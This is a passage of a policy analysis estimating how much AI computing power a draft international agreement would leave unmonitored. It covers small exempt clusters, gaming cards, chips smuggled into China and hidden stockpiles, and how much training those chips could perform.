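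Owners would also need to know in advance what they would have to do if the limit were cut. If they already had to register clusters above 2 H100-equivalents, officials could contact everyone affected on the first day and freeze large training runs until the chips were moved. Three halvings would take the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 2. One or two more would lower it to a single data-centre chip or a fast gaming card, and the parties could not enforce that limit without monitoring people's homes.

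## How much computing power would lawfully stay outside

The draft agreement limits the size of an unmonitored cluster but not the number of such clusters, so the total computing power left outside depends on how many small clusters exist. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Clusters within the draft's limit probably held between 1 and 5 percent of that, or 200,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents. Gaming cards would nominally add very roughly 10 million more, but their owners could use little of that to train a large model. The estimate of total sales is fairly well supported, but the figures for small clusters and gaming cards are much weaker because hardly anyone collects data on small owners.

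### The world's stock of AI chips

The total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, but its growth rate and market shares match Epoch AI's, so its estimate is probably not independent.

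Chips sold are a better basis for the draft agreement than chips running, because boxed and broken chips also count under it. Epoch AI likewise counts chips on delivery and does not subtract retired ones.

Nvidia doesn't publish regular sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from the company's revenue. It divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, it attributes about $126 billion to the H100 and H200, which at roughly $30,000 each is 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million outside China by October 2025. The method was less accurate for the newer B200 and B300, giving 2.5 million where Nvidia reported 3 million.

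Epoch AI estimates the number of Google TPUs by dividing what it thinks Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, by an estimated price per chip. Its figures for Amazon and Huawei rely more on analysts and occasional company statements. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

The total would be somewhat higher if the draft's unit used each chip's highest TPP instead of Epoch AI's 8-bit rate. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists about 940,000 B300s sold by late October 2025 and counts them as 2.4 million H100-equivalents. They would count as 3.6 million by highest TPP.

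The stock is also growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the 20 million of late 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. The estimates below use the 20 million because the 50 million is an extrapolation.

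### Why counts of known data centres are lower

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND report on training AI across several sites, gives much smaller numbers, with about 1.4 million H100-equivalents operating in the United States and 123,000 in Europe at the start of 2026. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Applied to 20 million, that share is about 14 million, ten times RAND's US figure.

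Installation delays explain only part of the gap, since 72 percent of even the lowest estimate of running chips is 8.6 million. The gap probably exists mainly because a count of data centres includes only sites that researchers have identified and measured. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI acknowledges this problem with its own map of large data centres, which covers a minority of the world's stock.

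Estimates for a few large users show that 1.4 million can't be the whole American total. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had about 500,000. Together, those sites would account for three quarters of the RAND figure. OpenAI was renting about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, mostly from other companies' data centres.

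Little of the missing capacity is likely to be in small clusters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. These companies operate very large data centres but seldom publish the number of chips in each building.

A government could require them to hand over their lists. Most of the gap should therefore close soon after declarations begin, and the sales total would then become a useful check. If declarations worldwide totaled 12 million H100-equivalents and designers had sold 20 million, inspectors would have 8 million left to explain. Some of those would be in lawful small clusters, so inspectors would need an estimate of that lawful share to judge how much might be hidden.

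### The distribution of cluster sizes

The best public data on cluster sizes leave out small clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems drawn from public sources from 2019 to 2025, and estimates that this sample held 10–20 percent of the world's capacity. It includes only systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they began operating. By 2025 the largest systems had more than 100,000 chips, so a new one needed over a thousand to qualify, which is more than 60 times the draft's limit.

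Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to this dataset. Pareto distributions describe quantities with many small values and a few enormous ones, such as personal wealth or city populations. The exponent, α, sets how quickly large values become rare. If α is 1, there are ten times as many clusters above 100 H100-equivalents as above 1,000. If α is 0.8, there are only about six times as many, so large clusters hold more of the total computing power.

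The share of capacity in small clusters follows from the curve. The number of clusters of size x is proportional to x^−(α+1). Multiplying by x gives the capacity at that size, which is proportional to x^−α. Adding this up from the smallest cluster, m, to the limit, L, and dividing by the sum from m to the largest cluster, M, gives:

share below L = (L^(1−α) − m^(1−α)) ÷ (M^(1−α) − m^(1−α))

When α is exactly 1, the formula becomes:

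share below L = ln(L ÷ m) ÷ ln(M ÷ m)

Suppose clusters range from 1 to 1 million H100-equivalents. With an exponent of 1, each doubling in cluster size holds the same total capacity. Four of the roughly twenty doublings between 1 and 1 million are below 16, so clusters smaller than 16 H100-equivalents hold 20 percent of total capacity (2.77 ÷ 13.8). With an exponent of 0.8, their share is 5 percent (0.74 ÷ 14.85).

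These percentages are illustrative because they are based on the assumption that the pattern among large clusters continues down to a single chip, across sizes for which the sample has no recent data. They also depend heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 0.6 puts only 0.8 percent of capacity below the limit, while 1.2 puts 45 percent there.

The choice of smallest and largest cluster has less effect. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. Using that as the largest cluster would lower the 20 percent to 18 and the 5 percent to about 4. Starting the curve at 0.1 H100-equivalents instead of 1 would raise the original figures to 31 and 7 percent.

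### Checking the curve against owners and products

The 20 percent figure looks much too high given the data on who owns the chips. The five largest companies own 71 percent of the world's capacity, about 10 percent is in China, and xAI has about 3 percent. That leaves roughly 16 percent for everyone else, including cloud companies such as CoreWeave that run large data centres. Clusters of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents could hold 20 percent only if the largest companies or Chinese owners kept a lot of their chips in clusters that small.

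Sales by product point the same way. The table in Epoch AI's sales data adds up to about 18 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, which divides into three groups:

| Chips | H100-equivalents sold | Likely to be in clusters below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs and Amazon's AI chips | 5.0 million | Hardly any, because the two companies mostly install them in their own data centres |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 6.4 million | Few, because most come in racks of 72 chips and even an eight-chip server exceeds the limit |
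| Older Nvidia chips, AMD and Huawei | 6.7 million | Some |

For small clusters to contain 20 percent of the total, they would have to contain more than half of the last group, which is hard to believe because the largest companies also bought H100s in huge numbers. A 5 percent share would require about 13 percent of the group, which is possible but may still be high. An exponent of 0.8 or a little lower therefore seems more realistic than 1.

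Even in the 5 percent case, there would be many owners. With 20 million H100-equivalents in total, the curve gives about 300,000 clusters below the limit, averaging just over 3 H100-equivalents each. If the parties required registration above 2 H100-equivalents, they would have to handle well over 100,000 entries.

The curve also leaves out the draft's memory limit, which brings some slower clusters, such as ten H200s, under monitoring. The true exempt share is therefore somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

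Omissions in the sales data, by contrast, make the estimate of computing power left outside too low. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia count in 2022, so it leaves out chips sold earlier, many of which may now belong to universities and small companies. It also counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, as zero for lack of information, although one analyst forecast sales of $2–3 billion in 2023. Cards like that suit an office with a single server better than a large training cluster.

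### Why so little is known about small clusters

Companies announce large clusters to impress investors and customers, but a firm that buys two servers has no reason to announce it. Such purchases are also hard to trace through Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and resell them. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be the server maker. Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of the owners it groups as "Other", a group that would include the owners of most small clusters.

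Researchers can't fill the gap with satellite images or power records either. A survey would miss owners who didn't reply, including some of those inspectors most wanted to find.

Server makers' order books would be a better source. A government could ask the largest makers how many AI servers they had delivered to each address, without asking for customers' names. That would show how many sites had received one server, two servers or fifty. Resold servers would be counted at the wrong address, and machines that cloud companies build for themselves would be missing, but those companies have few small sites. If negotiators collected these figures before choosing a size limit, they would no longer have to extrapolate from clusters of thousands of chips to clusters of ten.

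### Gaming cards

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its totals, but its method can be used to estimate their computing power roughly. Nvidia's gaming revenue was about $11 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, about a tenth of its $115 billion from data centres. However, gaming cards cost about a seventh as much as an H100 for the same rated speed. At launch prices of $549 for the RTX 5070 and $1,999 for the RTX 5090, the equivalent of one H100 in gaming cards costs $4,400–4,700.

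Nvidia receives only part of the retail price, because other companies make and sell most of the finished cards. If it receives between half and all of the price, $11 billion of revenue corresponds to about 2.4–5 million H100-equivalents a year. People keep gaming cards for several years, and older models did fewer operations per dollar. The cards in use might therefore total about 10 million H100-equivalents, though 5 million or 20 million would also fit these assumptions.

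Counting computers instead of revenue gives a similar answer. If 150 million gaming PCs were in use and the average card was half as fast as an RTX 5070, their combined computing power would be about 9 million H100-equivalents. Both estimates are rough and could be wrong by a factor of two, but they suggest that gaming cards have much more rated computing power than all the small clusters of data-centre chips combined.

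The total overstates the computing power available for training. Training often needs 32-bit running totals, which would reduce 10 million H100-equivalents to about 5 million, even before accounting for the difficulty of connecting the cards.

Memory is a harder limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 12 GB card can train a model of about 750 million parameters, and a 32 GB RTX 5090 can train one of 2 billion. The eight H100s in a single server together have enough memory for a model of 40 billion. Owners of gaming cards can divide a larger model among many cards, but the cards must then exchange data constantly.

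Home internet connections are far too slow for the usual way of training a model across many graphics cards. If many RTX 5090s each train a copy of a 2-billion-parameter model and share their adjustments after every step, each card has to send 4 GB per step, at two bytes per parameter. An H100 can send that much to another chip in the same server in about a hundredth of a second, while a home connection that uploads at 50 Mbit/s would need almost eleven minutes. Newer training methods exchange data less often, so slow links are less of an obstacle, but each card's memory is still a limit.

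The cards also belong to millions of people, who use them for other things and switch them off at night. Reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 800,000 RTX 5070s. A state would struggle to take control of that many home computers unnoticed, and recruiting that many volunteers would make the project public. Buying new cards and putting them in one building would be more practical, but the building would be far over the draft's limit if gaming cards count.

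For these reasons, an estimate of uncovered computing power should list gaming cards separately. Adding them to the data-centre chips would give a total of about 11 million H100-equivalents, which would make it seem that the draft leaves a third of the world's AI computing power unmonitored. The 1 million or fewer H100-equivalents in small clusters matter more, because those chips have more memory, often run around the clock and are easier to collect.

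### Limits of 8, 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents

The table repeats the calculation for other size limits. It assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in clusters of 1 to 1 million each. The last column gives how many clusters inspectors would have to monitor if the exponent were 0.8.

| Limit (H100-equivalents) | Exempt if α = 0.6 | Exempt if α = 0.8 | Exempt if α = 1 | Clusters above the limit (α = 0.8) |
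|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% (100,000) | 3.5% (700,000) | 15% (3 million) | 64,000 |
| 16 | 0.8% (160,000) | 5% (1 million) | 20% (4 million) | 37,000 |
| 100 | 2% (420,000) | 10% (2 million) | 33% (6.7 million) | 8,500 |
| 1,000 | 6% (1.2 million) | 20% (4 million) | 50% (10 million) | 1,300 |

Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 would reduce the exempt capacity by only 25 to 36 percent, depending on the exponent, because every cluster below 8 would still be exempt. It would also add about 27,000 clusters to monitor in the middle case.

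The middle case also shows that covering the last few percent of capacity means including many more clusters. A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents covers the 1,300 largest clusters, which hold 80 percent of the world's computing power. Lowering the limit to 100 adds about 7,000 clusters and another 10 percent. Lowering it again to 16 adds 28,000 clusters, with an average size of 37 H100-equivalents, but only 5 percent more computing power. This last step would cut the exempt total from 2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million. The case for it depends on what 2 million could do that 1 million could not, and on how much harder a secret project becomes when each site has to be smaller.

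The limit has almost no effect on gaming cards. Most households that own any have only one or two, and a limit of 8 H100-equivalents would still allow 18 RTX 5090s in one place. A higher limit would exempt more gaming cafés and rendering studios, but they probably hold a small share of the world's gaming cards.

The exempt capacity will change before any agreement takes effect. If it stayed at 5 percent of the total, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would include 2.5 million in small clusters. The share will probably fall, since newer chips come in units too large for the exemption.

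Second-hand sales could offset part of that fall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The H100 reached that age in 2026. As large data centres replace their H100s and H200s, smaller owners may buy the old chips. If a tenth of the 4.3 million sold by late 2025 moved into clusters below the limit, the exempt stock would grow by 430,000 H100-equivalents.

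Article V's rules on transfers and breaking up clusters would largely stop this once the agreement was in force, but they could not reverse earlier sales. Governments that expect to join could start recording second-hand sales of data-centre chips now, while most H100s are still in large data centres with known owners.

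## Undeclared chips and what the uncovered total could train

Small clusters holding a total of 200,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents would lawfully stay outside monitored facilities. Other chips that should be in those facilities could be missing because smugglers moved them, a government hid them, or their owners are in a country that never joined the treaty. Only the smuggled chips have a careful public estimate, about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That many chips in one place could repeat any training run of publicly known size in under three weeks.

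### Chips smuggled into China

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the figure at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The export estimate starts with cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, so Epoch AI discounted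 them. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that 10 to 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with 25 percent as the middle value. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and in the model most of them could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

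Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results, which narrows the interval. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because they rely on some of the same reports. The full range across both, 180,000 to 2.3 million, may better reflect the uncertainty.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Neither is a fully independent check, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

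More direct evidence confirms that the trade is large without fixing its size:

- CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data unreliable.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.
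- C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Smuggling chips into China breaks American export law, but selling them there is legal, so their owners have little reason to hide them from Beijing. If China joined the agreement, it would have to declare them like any other chips. Owners might still fear American penalties, since the United States would see the register, so the parties could agree not to punish anyone for chips declared by the deadline.

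Smuggling does more damage to verification. Inspectors would normally compare a country's declarations with sales records, but the records for smuggled chips show the wrong buyer or country. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total could be 400,000 or 1.6 million, since both lie within Epoch AI's interval. In the second case, 1.2 million would be undeclared.

### Stockpiles, military sites and countries outside the agreement

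Governments that expect a ban might buy chips beforehand and keep them out of the register. Barnett lists this as one way to lose track of hardware but does not quantify it, and no public estimate exists. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments recognised the implications of superintelligence. They also expected that even classified programmes had bought their chips through channels that left records.

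Those records would need to be more precise than today's public figures. Epoch AI's sales estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, so they would not reveal a million hidden among 20 million. Chips made and used in the same country are even harder to track, because no foreign seller has a record of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplied 20 million of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that the world may add that year, Huawei's output would be under 800,000. Hiding a tenth of that output would leave up to 80,000 H100-equivalents outside the regime.

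Military sites have no public estimate either. El Capitan, the American weapons-simulation machine, is openly acknowledged and has about 44,000 H100-equivalents at a single site. Barnett points out that rivals can't confirm what is inside a building they aren't allowed to enter, so a state with nothing to hide has the same problem as one that is cheating.

Customs data at least put an upper limit on the computing power of countries that stay out of the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Most of these countries would probably join an agreement that both powers supported. If those that refused held a tenth of this computing power, they would have 360,000 H100-equivalents.

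MIRI argues that such a stock would shrink, because chips wear out and the parties would refuse to sell replacements. This would hinder a programme that needs many years, but the decline would be slow. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. However, the parties would often know where these chips were, so they could watch them and respond with sanctions or, at the extreme, by disabling the hardware. A state that leaves the agreement raises a similar problem. The draft would require it to help neutralise its covered clusters during the 12-month notice period, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

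| Source of uncovered chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million), if China declared none | Court cases, press reports and a model of the market |
| Stockpiles hidden before the agreement | No public estimate | – |
| Secret military sites | No public estimate | – |
| Countries outside the agreement | 0–3.6 million | Customs data, assuming the United States and China join |

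The rows overlap, since a government could hide smuggled chips in a military site. Adding the rows together would also combine hardware belonging to rivals who would never share it.

### From chips to training runs

On the drafters' assumptions about precision and utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so it would need 32 years to reach the Strict Threshold. For any pool of chips:

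training FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × years × 3.1 × 10^22

A pool of 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, or 3,000 times the Strict Threshold.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used more, nearly 10^27 calculations, to train GPT-6 Astra. In a year, the pool of 100,000 chips could do six training runs the size of Grok 4's or three the size of GPT-6 Astra's, or half as many if it trained in 16-bit numbers.

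Strong models may need less than these maximums. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published data on how Anthropic's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the release also disclosed that most of the company's frontier models used at most 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training, and many used considerably less. The pool of 100,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

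backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. One reader replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest could have used more. The reader added that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities need, and thought that a model on the level of Claude Fable 5.0 might still take 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

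### Absolute amounts and percentages

The number of operations a training run needs doesn't depend on what share of the world's AI chips a regime covers, even if that share is 99 percent. Scher and colleagues therefore judge the danger by the number of unmonitored chips. Barnett agrees that a regime could fail while monitoring most of the world's hardware, if the remainder was enough for one large training run.

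The table applies the formula to an estimated world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It assumes that one owner controls all the uncovered chips and runs them as efficiently as a normal cluster.

| Share uncovered | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 10 months |
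| 1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10^27 | 84 minutes | 29 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 3 × 10^28 | 17 minutes | 6 days |

Even the 0.1 percent case allows about 600 runs at the Strict Threshold in a year.

A fixed coverage percentage also permits more hidden hardware as the stock grows. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the *AI 2040* scenario's target of 98.5 percent coverage would leave 300,000 uncovered. If the stock reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, the same target would leave 750,000 uncovered.

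Percentages make more sense in that scenario, where supervised developers keep improving AI, than under the draft agreement. A secret project with 1 percent of the chips would have to compete with supervised developers who had most of the rest, and would usually be behind them. The draft agreement caps everyone's training at 10^24 FLOP, so a secret project would have no one to catch up with and could train for as long as it needed.

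Even the scenario's approach works only for a limited time. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, reports that the plan assumes untrackable computing power will become feasible in about ten years. According to backslashN, the plan would make improved algorithms public because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computation than the planners thought, smaller hidden clusters can use those algorithms too. In that case, a reader concluded, the plan's pause could not last as long.

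### Why the raw total overstates the danger

The pool in the table is hypothetical, because nobody controls all the uncovered chips. The smuggled ones belong to many Chinese companies, which bought them to do paid work. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government that wanted to combine the chips would have to seize them or persuade their owners to cooperate, and either would involve many people.

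Chips in different places also train less efficiently than the same chips in one building. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, although it used proper AI chips. Using home computers and phones would be harder still. It cites an estimate from the *AI 2040* plan that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could enlist that many in secret.

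Methods for training over slow links are improving, so scattering chips will probably reduce efficiency less in future. Nobody has measured the loss at the scale of a hidden national programme. If scattered chips worked at a tenth of normal efficiency, a million H100-equivalents could still perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, six times the compute used to train Grok 4. At a hundredth, they could perform about 60 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

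Putting the chips in one place avoids the penalty but makes them easier to find. The chips for a site with 20,000 H100s would cost about $620 million, and the site would draw around 28 megawatts with cooling. Intelligence services could probably detect a site that large. It would also need construction workers, electricians, cooling technicians and researchers, and Scher and colleagues expect that any of them might talk, even if the government had chosen them for their discretion. The middle assumption in Epoch AI's model is that three quarters of chip smuggling never comes to light, which is a reason not to rely too much on detection. But a training project may be harder to hide than smuggling, because it has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, whereas smugglers can finish a deal and move on.

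These obstacles hinder a frontier-sized run much more than a run at the Strict Threshold. Detection from outside becomes uncertain at about 1,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site of that size would need 16 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but 12 days to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Someone with 300 H100s, the size of one ordinary grey-market order, could reach it in 39 days without linking distant sites or recruiting a large staff.

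### How complete coverage would have to be

The table shows the coverage each training limit would require if the draft's two-year standard applied to all the world's uncovered chips combined, instead of to a single cluster. The last two columns assume that scattering the chips cuts their efficiency to a tenth.

| Training limit | Uncovered H100-equivalents allowed | Coverage needed | Allowed at a tenth of the efficiency | Coverage needed |
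|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 99.99992% | 160 | 99.9992% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 99.992% | 16,000 | 99.92% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 99.92% | 160,000 | 99.2% |

No published estimate suggests that inspectors could achieve the coverage in the top row. That coverage would leave only two servers unmonitored worldwide, while the draft's exemption lawfully leaves out 1 to 5 percent of the stock. Counting chips therefore can't guarantee that nobody exceeds 10^24 FLOP. Enforcing that limit against a determined cheat depends on whistleblowers, intelligence and the fear of being caught.

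A secret run slightly above the Strict Threshold would break the agreement without necessarily endangering anyone, because the drafters left a safety margin. The coverage needed for safety depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, which nobody knows. If it took 10^27 FLOP, the 98.5 percent target would be enough only if the 300,000 missing chips worked at no more than about 5 percent of normal efficiency. If algorithms then became three times as efficient each year, that limit would fall to 0.6 percent after two years.
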